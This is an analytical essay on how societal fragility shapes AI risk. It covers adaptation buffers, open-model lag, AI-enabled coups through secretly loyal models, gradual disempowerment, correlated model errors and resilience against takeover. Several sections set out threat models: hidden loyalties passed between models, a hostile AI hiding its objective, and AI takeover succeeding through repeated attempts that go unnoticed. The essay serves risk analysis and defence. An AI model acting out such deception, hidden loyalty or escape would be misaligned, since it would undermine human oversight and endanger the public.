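The search would have to be extremely reliable. If a country has ten submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance that at least one survives is still 65 per cent, and a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads. This assumes that the submarines' fates are independent, but a breakthrough in detection might expose all ten at once. Britain and France, which often have only one submarine each at sea, would be vulnerable much sooner. But AI can't find a signal that no sensor has recorded, and light and radio waves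 don't travel far through seawater.

AI could also improve missile defence. If a country retaliates with 100 missiles and each meets one interceptor, raising the interceptors' accuracy from 50 to 90 per cent would reduce the number that get through from 50 to 10. The retaliating country could respond by building more missiles, which would preserve deterrence but lead to an arms race.

In a crisis, AI could check a warning against far more data than officers can read in a few minutes. It could also make a false alarm seem more authoritative, so that someone in Stanislav Petrov's position would be less willing to doubt it. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement did not stop either country from using AI to prepare the information those people would act on.

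### Adaptation buffers and the lag of open models

Even if AI eventually helps defenders more than attackers, attackers may benefit first. How much harm they can do then depends partly on adaptation time, which is how long people have to build defences between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. The AI policy researcher Toner calls this period an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

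The buffer exists because only a few companies can afford to train the best model at any given time. The cost of matching that model then falls quickly, so Toner concludes that governments could control the most advanced systems for a while but could not keep any fixed level of capability scarce for ever. She compares this to a world in which nuclear bombs needed less and less uranium, where inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She would rather use the buffer to strengthen society's defences, for example by improving power companies' security and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also recommends adaptation, but as a complement to limits on which systems companies develop and how those systems spread.

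People can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability or by forecasting it earlier. Suppose a defence takes twelve months to build, and a capability becomes widely available four months after it first appears. If work on the defence starts when the capability appears, society is exposed for eight months. If a forecast allows work to start six months earlier, the exposure falls to two months. Delaying the capability's spread by two months as well would remove the exposure. Toner supports both approaches, provided the delay is temporary.

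Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, offer one way to measure the buffer. Users can modify them to remove their safeguards. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an open model far more helpful to someone trying to create a pandemic. Once an open model has a dangerous capability, its developer can no longer control who uses that capability.

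In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) used an index that combines many tests. They found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found a lag of three months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) used a different index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched the performance of a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

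These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public tests understate the lag by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of four months would really be nearly eight. The lag also varies between skills, so the average may not apply to biology or hacking. In Epoch AI's test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture, for example, open models were about seven months behind.

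The lag gives an advantage to defenders who can use the best closed models. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a four-month lead lets closed models complete tasks about 1.8 times as long, and an eight-month lead about 3.3 times as long. But an attacker doesn't need to match the best model to exploit an old flaw in a hospital's computers.

Adaptation time can be longer than the lag. A company may test a model for months before releasing it, and defenders gain that time if the company warns them or gives them early access. An open model may also need expensive computers at first. Toner estimates that it often takes a couple of years for a capability that once needed a world-class computing cluster to run on a powerful laptop. The cost of the computers wouldn't stop a well-funded criminal group, though it might delay a teenager at home.

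A browser maker can fix many flaws in four months, but most defences take longer. Even the COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence that may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. Work on defences like these has to begin well before the dangerous capability appears.

### Responding to problems as they arise

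The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident that society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if the models improve quickly. Developers have to turn new methods into products, and companies then have to find uses for them, train staff and reorganise work. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity, because their owners had to redesign buildings and production around it. Adoption is slower still where mistakes can kill people, as in medicine. If AI spreads this slowly, people can notice problems and correct them while they are small.

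Narayanan and Kapoor also prefer defences close to the point of attack. An AI model asked to write a marketing email often can't tell that the sender is a fraudster, but an email filter can check where the message came from and where its links lead. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* continues their argument, accepting that people may misuse AI but warning of the burden of trying to stop the technology from spreading. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Open-weight models have no comparable bottleneck once people have downloaded them.

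Some kinds of AI adoption have been very fast. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that using a chatbot is very different from giving it control of a power station. Their argument is strongest for dangers that arise when companies depend on AI for critical work, since the companies' own caution delays those dangers.

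The argument is weaker for deliberate attacks. A criminal gang doesn't need a regulator's approval and loses little if an experiment fails. The caution that stops a hospital from relying on untested AI also delays its defences, so slow diffusion can leave defenders behind attackers. Attackers have practical difficulties too, as the biology trial suggests, because knowledge is of limited use to someone who can't do the laboratory work. They have fewer in cybersecurity, where an attack may need only a computer and an internet connection.

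Nielsen agrees that people normally allow innovation and deal with problems as they arise, and that this usually works well. He thinks that for every slow response, as with asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of cases in which existing institutions largely overcame the early problems. He expects this approach to keep working in the short term. But he worries about superintelligent AI, meaning systems that outperform people at almost every intellectual task and can also act in the physical world. Such systems might discover dangerous technologies too quickly for institutions to keep up.

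Protecting the ozone layer is a common example of a successful response. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain gases could damage the layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to limit them. Thirteen years was soon enough because the damage built up gradually, measurements could confirm it, and manufacturers found substitutes. An engineered disease might meet none of these conditions. It could do most of its damage within months, and the first clear evidence of the danger might be the outbreak itself.

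Nielsen also doubts that experts will always recognise a danger in time. Admiral William Leahy, a senior military adviser to President Truman, insisted, speaking as "an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. He relied on his expertise, but the bomb worked on a different principle from any explosive he knew. This is one case, and experts also overestimate dangers, but it is a reason not to rely entirely on forecasts to lengthen the adaptation buffer.

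Nielsen offers a good objection to his own view. If you had told people in 5000 BC that individuals would one day have a thousand times as much destructive power, they would probably have expected ruin. Instead, people developed the rule of law, democracy and other institutions that restrain the use of that power. But they had thousands of years to do it, so their success is little evidence that people could manage a similar change in five years.

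Much of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become and how soon. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become superintelligent in the way Nielsen assumes, and Nielsen accepts that their approach suits the problems of the next few years. Toner, whose position is in between, thinks adaptation is the best response to misuse but is pessimistic about our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political upheaval.

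Governments have to decide how much to prepare before this disagreement is resolved, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may commit themselves to measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be unprepared when the harm comes. The dilemma is least severe for measures that would be useful anyway. For example, a hospital that replaces its unsupported computers is safer from today's criminals, however AI develops.

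## How AI could weaken institutions that depend on people

AI could also help people who already hold power. Even a totalitarian ruler needs soldiers and police to obey orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers and taxpayers to fund them. Any of these people can refuse, and a ruler who expects refusal has a reason to demand less.

In March 1920, rebel soldiers seized Berlin, and the nationalist politician Wolfgang Kapp declared himself chancellor of Germany. Army commanders would not fire on the rebels, and the elected government fled. But millions of workers went on strike and many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, so he gave up after four days. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside anyway and, about two and a half hours after the declaration, voted 190 to 0 to demand that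 he lift it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, and it credited the quick vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders only passively.

Taxpayers can also restrain rulers, though slowly. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war with the Scots. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that modern states depend on their citizens in a similar way. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Companies also depend on their employees, who can strike, resign or report a crime.

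This check often fails, and many dictators have found all the help they needed. *The Law of Constitutional Capture* suggests this is partly because officials follow a legal system's basic rules when they expect other officials to follow them. A general who expects his colleagues to refuse an illegal order can safely refuse it himself, but one who expects them to obey may risk his life by refusing.

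Suppose that a coup needs twenty commanders, that each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 12 per cent. If AI systems that always obey replace fifteen of them, the chance that the coup goes ahead rises to 59 per cent. Real commanders watch one another, so the 12 per cent figure is probably too low, but a coup is still easier when it needs fewer people.

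### Coups without accomplices

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could make most accomplices unnecessary. They have in mind systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons research, strategy and hacking. In outline, their argument is:

1. People who seize power have always needed many others to help them.
2. Sufficiently capable AI could do the work of those helpers.
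3. A few people could gain control of that AI.
4. They could then take over a country even if almost everyone else in it objected.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways to gain such control. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey him personally. The head of an AI company could train models to be secretly loyal to him, and the army might install them without knowing about that loyalty. If the company used those models to build their successors, the models could pass the loyalty on. A small group might also keep the most capable models to itself and so have more expert planners and hackers than any opponent.

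The argument assumes that governments will let machines control enough force to overpower the people who still carry weapons. Armies could refuse to do this, though refusing will be harder for a country that expects its enemies to automate. The argument also assumes that nobody discovers the plot in time. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested a similar problem by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could not examine the model's internal workings or training data, failed. An army that buys a model without that access may be in the same position, and real conspirators would try harder to hide what they had done.

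One group may find it difficult to keep exclusive access to the most capable AI, because open models are only a short time behind the leading released models. They may be further behind the models that companies use internally and never release.

AI could also be a stronger check on power than people. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with coups, and a model has no family for a dictator to threaten. If copies of one model held all twenty posts in the example and that model had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the coup would fail about as often as it does with twenty people. But anyone who could secretly retrain the model could change all twenty answers at once, so the protection depends on who can alter the model and who can inspect it for changes.

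### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people, but they do not do so automatically.
2. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot work without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.
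4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. For example, companies that profit from AI can spend the money on lobbying.
6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or influence what happens, and the loss could be permanent.

In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. Companies make what people want largely because people earn the money to buy it. If AI does the work more cheaply, a company that keeps its human staff may lose out to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues make the same argument about governments, since a country that keeps human officials and officers could fall behind its rivals.

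People could become richer while this happened. If the economy grew tenfold and labour's share of it fell from 60 to 10 per cent, total wages would still rise by two thirds. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. That would happen only if human owners and governments failed to secure even a small part of an enormous amount of wealth, so the claim needs much more support than the relative version.

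A period of rising wages may be little reassurance to workers. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models how AI could displace people across companies. If each company combines people with machines, the human share can shrink continuously as AI improves. But if some companies use only people and others only machines, little may change until machines become slightly cheaper than people, and then the human companies all disappear together.

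For some time, people will probably compete more with other people who use AI than with AI alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) notes that these teams could win by being faster, even if their work reflects their members' values less faithfully. The study examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found a severe potential to distort users' beliefs, values or actions in fewer than one in a thousand. This is a useful measure of effects on individuals, but a government could lose interest in its citizens even if no chatbot had misled them.

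Even if every AI system does what its owner wants, the owners may not stay in charge. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that owners could supervise AI that works so fast and on such a scale, and they expect owners who insist on supervising it to lose business. If owners do keep control, the result might be rule by a small group of them, and most people would still have lost their influence.

### Whether votes, property and protest would be enough

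Power looms and tractors replaced much labour, yet ordinary people in industrial countries ended up with more political power than their ancestors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports the optimists' view that AI will likewise bring rapid growth and new kinds of work. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to decide what to calculate. AI may be able to do both, as well as the new jobs created by the growth it brings. We can't tell from history whether it will, because no earlier machine was capable of this. If people stay better than AI at even a modest number of essential tasks, they will keep some of their bargaining power.

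Retired people are a better counterexample. They do little paid work, but governments in many democracies protect their pensions because retired people vote. Votes can therefore protect a group whose labour nobody needs. But retired people also live among workers, soldiers and judges who have a reason to support them because they expect to grow old, and people replaced by AI might not have such allies.

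Property is another possible protection. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal form for companies that AI runs and people own. It answers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment by arguing that the profits of automation have to go to somebody. Human owners would also have a reason to stop an AI system from spending the company's assets on its own aims. But they would need to understand what the system was doing and have a state willing to enforce their rights.

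Several writers compare a state whose wealth comes from AI to one that lives on oil. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the danger the "intelligence curse". If wealth comes from renting AI workers, those in power have less reason to invest in people, just as oil revenue can free a government from depending on its taxpayers. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax the use of AI while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where the state spends heavily on its citizens. These two countries are better evidence that people can be fairly comfortable and still have little say in how they are governed.

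Even the link between oil and dictatorship is uncertain. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) tracked countries over long periods and found that growing reliance on oil and minerals did not make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of revenue if they are already established. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither their work nor their taxes.

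A tax on AI would also make governments depend on AI for their income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution can shift the problem from the economy to the state, because people who live on government payments have less leverage over the government, and the government has more over them. The tax would therefore work well against poverty but do little about people's loss of influence.

AI could strengthen the institutions people use to govern themselves. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which British volunteers discussed political questions in small groups. They preferred an AI system's summaries of their shared views to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Tools like this help people work out what they want, but they don't oblige a government to provide it.

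Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual decline describe feedback that makes matters worse but ignore feedback that would slow the decline, such as resistance. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 over issues that included AI. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States and may absorb the shock better, so a single worldwide decline is less likely.

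Jedlička's examples also show that resistance works when the people resisting are still needed. The writers won limits on how studios could use AI because the studios still needed writers. The British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and the machines stayed in use. People who want to keep their influence should therefore use it while others still need their work. Jedlička acknowledges that a suppressed revolt might delay change for decades or permanently set a society's path.

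*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that people lose influence permanently only if they also lose every realistic means of regaining it. Dependence on AI is not enough to cause this, since people depend on power stations without being controlled by them. Kulveit and colleagues think automated police and surveillance could stop protests before they began. This part of their argument relies on much the same assumption as the argument about coups, that machines can replace the people who might refuse to shoot. A law that keeps people in command of police and soldiers would therefore help against both dangers. Competition between AI companies makes a coup harder because nobody has exclusive access to advanced AI, but it also adds to the pressure to hand decisions over to AI.

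### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt and has one main cause, such as a superintelligent system that seizes the world's resources to pursue its goal. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes irreversible collapse. Kulveit's gradual disempowerment differs from both because nothing has to collapse, and services such as trains might keep running normally throughout.

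Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a story set in 2040. One strand of it goes like this:

1. Criminals break into household devices such as smart refrigerators. Each case looks like an isolated theft of data.
2. They link the hijacked devices into AI-run networks powerful enough to attack electricity grids.
3. Meanwhile, automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fabricated videos have left people unsure what to believe.
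4. A cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow.
5. Governments that face unrest at home, and publics that trust nobody, can't organise a common response. Regional conflicts grow into wars, and civilisation may never recover.

The early steps are plausible, and the story shows how lost trust could turn a technical failure into a political one. But its trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the story does not establish that the earlier harms were decisive. The last step is the least explained. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example, although the pandemic brought down no state.

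A society's stability depends on whether people repair damage as fast as it occurs. Every society has crime, unemployment and propaganda, so their presence doesn't show that a collapse is approaching. Suppose that a society can absorb a shock of 100 units, and that each year's troubles reduce this capacity by 6. If people restore 6 units a year, the society can withstand these troubles indefinitely. If they restore only 5, its capacity falls to 50 after fifty years, and a shock of 60 that it could once have survived will make it collapse.

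If harm is accumulating, a society should take longer and longer to recover from similar shocks, and trouble in one area should increasingly set off trouble in others. A bank failure that once led to an inquiry might now lead to riots. If recovery times stay the same while AI spreads, that counts against this hypothesis.

Without such tests, the accumulative hypothesis is as hard to falsify as Taleb and Blyth's account of suppressed unrest, because continued calm never counts against either. Kasirzadeh responds to the related objection that the process is too complex to predict by arguing that a realistic account has to be complex. She proposes monitoring and computer simulations, but does not say where the thresholds are or which warning signs would reveal them. Until somebody answers those questions, the hypothesis is more useful as a reason to measure society's ability to recover than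 as a forecast.

### Dependence on a few AI models

Organisations that rely on the same AI model can fail at the same time for the same reason, as CrowdStrike's customers did. The market is already concentrated. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, estimated in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88 per cent of business spending on access to language models. The firm has invested in Anthropic, which may have biased its estimates of each company's share but is less likely to have biased the finding that three suppliers dominate.

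A second supplier helps only if it does not fail at the same time as the first. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of many websites, made ChatGPT and its competitor Claude unavailable to many users. A file that Cloudflare's software used to tell people from bots had grown too large for the software to handle. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours. A company that had bought access to both chatbots as a precaution might have lost both, because both relied on Cloudflare, a supplier the company did not deal with directly.

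Models can also make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built the models.

Having one model check another is a common safeguard, but it works less well when the models make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two models misses 5 per cent of fraudulent payments. If their mistakes were independent, only 0.25 per cent of frauds would get past both. If the second model misses half of the frauds that the first one misses, 2.5 per cent get through, ten times as many. A criminal who discovers what both models overlook can also use the same trick at every bank that relies on them. Competition between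 suppliers therefore offers less protection than it appears to unless their models fail in different ways.

### Loss of the skill needed as a backup

An AI outage does little harm if people can do the work themselves. If a hospital's staff can handle 90 per cent of their normal work without AI, the hospital loses the equivalent of one hour's work in a ten-hour outage. If their skills have faded until they can handle only half, it loses five hours' work.

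There is some evidence that people's skills fade when they rely on AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun to use AI that points out possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without AI, the share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, and the doctors may have been busier in the later period, so AI might not have caused the whole drop. Still, the result suggests that even experts can lose some skill within months.

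Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skill. In a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI users averaged 50 per cent on a test afterwards, against 67 per cent for the others, and had not finished the work significantly faster. Those who asked the assistant to explain things, instead of just having it write the code, did considerably better, so the loss depends partly on how people use AI. Nobody can tell from one short task how much skill programmers would lose over a career.

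Skills can also disappear before AI can replace them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that students have less reason to train for work they expect machines to take over, and employers have less reason to teach them. If training takes ten years, a country that stops it too early can't quickly correct the mistake. Meanwhile, the people with the old skills will retire, including some who would notice when the AI was wrong.

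People can keep a skill that machines have made mostly unnecessary by practicing it. Autopilots do much of the flying on airliners, and in 2013 the American aviation regulator advised airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often because it had found more handling errors. Such practice costs money and brings no benefit on an ordinary day, so companies under competitive pressure will tend to cut it unless a regulator or insurer insists on it.

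## What fragility implies for how dangerous advanced AI is

The more fragile a society is, the less capable an AI system has to be to cause a catastrophe in it. Each society has a capability threshold, the lowest level of ability at which an AI system, or a person using one, could cause a catastrophe there. Hospitals that can work on paper and power grids that restart quickly raise this threshold, while software that nobody updates and skills that nobody practises lower it.

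Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, describes a hostile AI system sent to the middle of the Amazon jungle with the small data centre it runs on, where it could do nothing of interest. The system might also be severely constrained in seventeenth-century London. It would be dangerous today because almost anyone can rent computing power, and people deal with one another through text, voice and video that AI can fake. Yet seventeenth-century London was far more vulnerable to plague and fire than a modern city is. The threshold at which AI becomes dangerous depends on the weaknesses it can reach, so a society can be sturdy in most other ways and still have a low threshold.

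The danger from advanced AI depends on how fragile society is as well as on what AI can do, so two people who agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 can still disagree about how dangerous it will be.

If those abilities grow exponentially, a single improvement in resilience only delays the danger. Suppose AI's ability to attack doubles every 4.7 months, which is how fast AISI found the length of cyber tasks AI can complete to be doubling. A society that learned to withstand attackers four times as capable as before would gain two doublings, or about nine months, and one that could withstand attackers ten times as capable would gain about sixteen. The length of a task is a poor measure of harm, and the growth may slow. But defences would have to keep improving for as long as AI does to hold it below the threshold.

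### A worked example

How much fragility matters depends on the danger. The numbers in this example are invented. They cover three things that might happen over the next few decades, and the chance that each would then cause society to fail:

| Danger | Chance that it arises | Chance that a robust society then fails | Chance that a fragile society then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | 20% | 5% | 30% |
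| Cascading accident | 30% | 2% | 20% |
| Attempted AI takeover | 5% | 80% | 90% |

The risk from each danger is the chance that it arises multiplied by the chance that society then fails. For the robust society, this gives 1 per cent for misuse, 0.6 per cent for accidents and 4 per cent for takeover. For the fragile society, it gives 6 per cent each for misuse and accidents, and 4.5 per cent for takeover. If the dangers are independent, the robust society's total risk is 1 − (0.99 × 0.994 × 0.96), or about 5.5 per cent, and the fragile society's is 1 − (0.94 × 0.94 × 0.955), or about 15.6 per cent.

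Fragility nearly triples the risk, and misuse and accidents account for about 95 per cent of the increase. Takeover is slightly more likely to succeed in the fragile society than in the robust one, but it falls from the largest of the three dangers to the smallest because the other two grow more.

These results depend on how likely a takeover attempt is. Suppose that people in the fragile society can either make it robust or halve the chance that AI attempts a takeover:

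| | Total risk if the chance of a takeover attempt is 5% | Total risk if it is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile society, no action | 15.6% | 51.4% |
| People make society robust | 5.5% | 41.0% |
| People halve the chance of a takeover attempt | 13.6% | 31.5% |

Making society robust lowers the risk by about ten percentage points in both cases. Halving the chance of a takeover attempt lowers it by only two points in one case and by twenty in the other. People may therefore disagree about whether to prioritize resilience because they disagree about how likely AI is to attempt a takeover, even if they agree about how fragile society is.

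Assuming that the dangers are independent hardly affects the totals, which would be 5.6 and 16.5 per cent if no two dangers ever arose in the same future. The assumption that society has the same chance of failing whether dangers strike separately or together is more misleading. A hostile AI system might cause blackouts deliberately, or act during an accident that had already exhausted the emergency services. If harm grows faster than the size of the shock, society would be more likely to fail in such cases, so the example probably understates how much fragility adds to the danger. The example also treats fragility as fixed, whereas on Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis AI could gradually make a robust society fragile.

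### Resilience against a far more capable adversary

In the example, resilience barely helps against a takeover. Many people who worry about superintelligent AI would expect it to help even less. Someone who plays Go against the program AlphaGo can be sure of losing without being able to predict its moves. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. If a conflict with superintelligent AI would be similar, repairing the weaknesses we know about would do little good, because the AI would find others.

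Nintil replies that the odds of such a conflict are not fixed. The essay considers an AI system that lacks the abilities sceptics doubt most, such as advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement and the power to persuade anyone of anything, but has speed, perfect memory and superior planning. It compares this system to a company the size of Google whose employees can read one another's thoughts, forget nothing and think a hundred times faster than other people. It argues that these abilities would be enough to endanger humanity, given time.

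But a system like this would need money, computing power, and either human helpers or robots, all of which people control. It would probably try to get them by hacking, bribery and impersonation, and defenders can make each of these harder. For example, Nintil expects the most capable models to be too large for home computers, so a hostile system could usefully copy itself only to large data centres. Good security at a handful of cloud companies would then prevent most of the spread, even if nearly every home computer were insecure.

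Reviewers of the essay thought this too optimistic. One pointed to a simulation in which computers in eight cities on three continents trained a large model together at most 3.5 times more slowly than usual. Others expected engineers to find ways to shrink models. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is another reason for doubt, because companies that host AI models are among those that would have to keep a hostile system out.

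Superior intelligence also helps more in some fields than in others. Nintil expects unpleasant surprises in software, where an attacker can test a plan exactly before using it. In one attack, hackers took over phones by building a working computer out of the instructions in an old image format. Politics is much less predictable, and no amount of intelligence would let a system plan a civil war as precisely as a chess game, or predict the toss of a fair coin. The writer Gwern Branwen answers a similar argument by observing that a small advantage can decide a competition, as in chess, where a slightly better choice at each move makes victory almost certain.

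Suppose that a takeover requires six steps and that a moderately superior AI system has a 90 per cent chance of completing each one, so that it succeeds 53 per cent of the time. If defences reduce the chance at each step to 80 per cent, it succeeds only 26 per cent of the time. But if it can fail unnoticed and start again, ten independent attempts raise its chance of at least one success to 95 per cent, so detecting failed attempts is as important as blocking them.

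Now suppose that the system is so capable that it completes each step 99 per cent of the time. Its attempt would succeed 94 per cent of the time, and still 74 per cent of the time if defences reduced its success at every step to 95 per cent. The pessimists are therefore roughly right about an overwhelmingly superior adversary, but wrong if they extend the conclusion to every system that might attempt a takeover. AI will probably pass through a range in which its advantage is moderate. Resilience could also delay an attempt, because a system that plans well would have little reason to act before its chances were good. The delay would give people more time to discover that the system was hostile.

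### Why aligned AI could still be dangerous

Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend them to pursue. It seems like the obvious remedy for takeover, but Nielsen argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligent AI confers, whether people or machines wield it. His argument runs as follows:

1. People will want AI that understands the world as deeply as possible, because that understanding brings enormous benefits.
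2. The same understanding makes it easier to create dangerous technologies. Quantum mechanics, for example, led to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons.
3. A developer can train one system to refuse dangerous requests, but armies, intelligence agencies and open-source groups will want different limits or none.
4. The danger therefore spreads even if every developer keeps control of its own system.

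Nielsen thinks an unrestricted system is easier to build than an aligned one, because a developer can check whether a system understands reality, while people have to agree on what it should refuse to do and keep revising that agreement. He also thinks a system's safety depends on its environment. Safer matches, for example, are not enough to make a city safe from fire.

Nielsen goes further and argues that much alignment work has increased the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to give answers like the ones they prefer. It made ChatGPT polite enough to be a very successful product, which helped start a race towards superintelligence. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he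 says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

The worked example shows when this could be true. Suppose that alignment research halves the chance of an attempted takeover but makes AI so useful and widespread that misuse and accidents become 50 per cent more likely. Total risk then rises from 15.6 to 19.1 per cent in the fragile society but falls from 5.5 to 4.3 per cent in the robust society, because the robust society can cope with most of the additional misuse and accidents. Nielsen's criticism is therefore an argument for more resilience at least as much as for less alignment research.

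Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects that if a single superintelligent system becomes dominant, everything depends on that system's goals. Nielsen agrees that we need aligned AI, but he expects the market to supply plenty of alignment because companies want obedient products. He would rather see more work on governance and on defences outside the companies. He judges any project by whether it makes AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

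This reply is weak because customers pay only for the alignment they can see. They notice when a chatbot is rude or ignores an instruction, but they can't reward a company for preventing behaviour that would appear only once a system was too powerful to correct. The market may supply too little of that kind of alignment for the same reason it supplies too little resilience.

Nintil adds that if an unaligned system could easily take over the world, an aligned one could do so for its owner. Even if AI is aligned, then, a small group might be able to impose its wishes on everyone else unless society is also resilient. Barriers against a hostile AI, such as strong security and requiring several independent institutions to agree, would also obstruct a group attempting an AI-assisted coup.

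### Resilience among the ways humanity might survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne begin with a two-premise argument for doom. AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, one of these premises must be false, and the three philosophers describe four main ways that could happen:

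- **Technical plateau:** scientific obstacles prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make it extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has no goal that would lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any system that does have such a goal.

They treat these as four layers of protection, only one of which has to work. To estimate the risk, they multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the ones before it have failed. Someone who gives each layer a 50 per cent chance of working gets a 6.25 per cent chance of doom. The chance of doom is 66 per cent if each layer has a 10 per cent chance of working, and one in ten thousand if each has a 90 per cent chance. They use "doom" to include near-extinction and a loss of human autonomy as well as extinction.

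The list leaves out resilience, partly because the philosophers define an "extremely powerful" system as one with the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. On that definition, a more resilient society has fewer extremely powerful systems to worry about. Technical progress would not have to stop so early, and a ban could permit more capable systems. Oversight could also be less reliable, because a hostile system that escaped notice would do less damage before somebody disabled it. Resilience would help least with alignment, which concerns the systems' goals.

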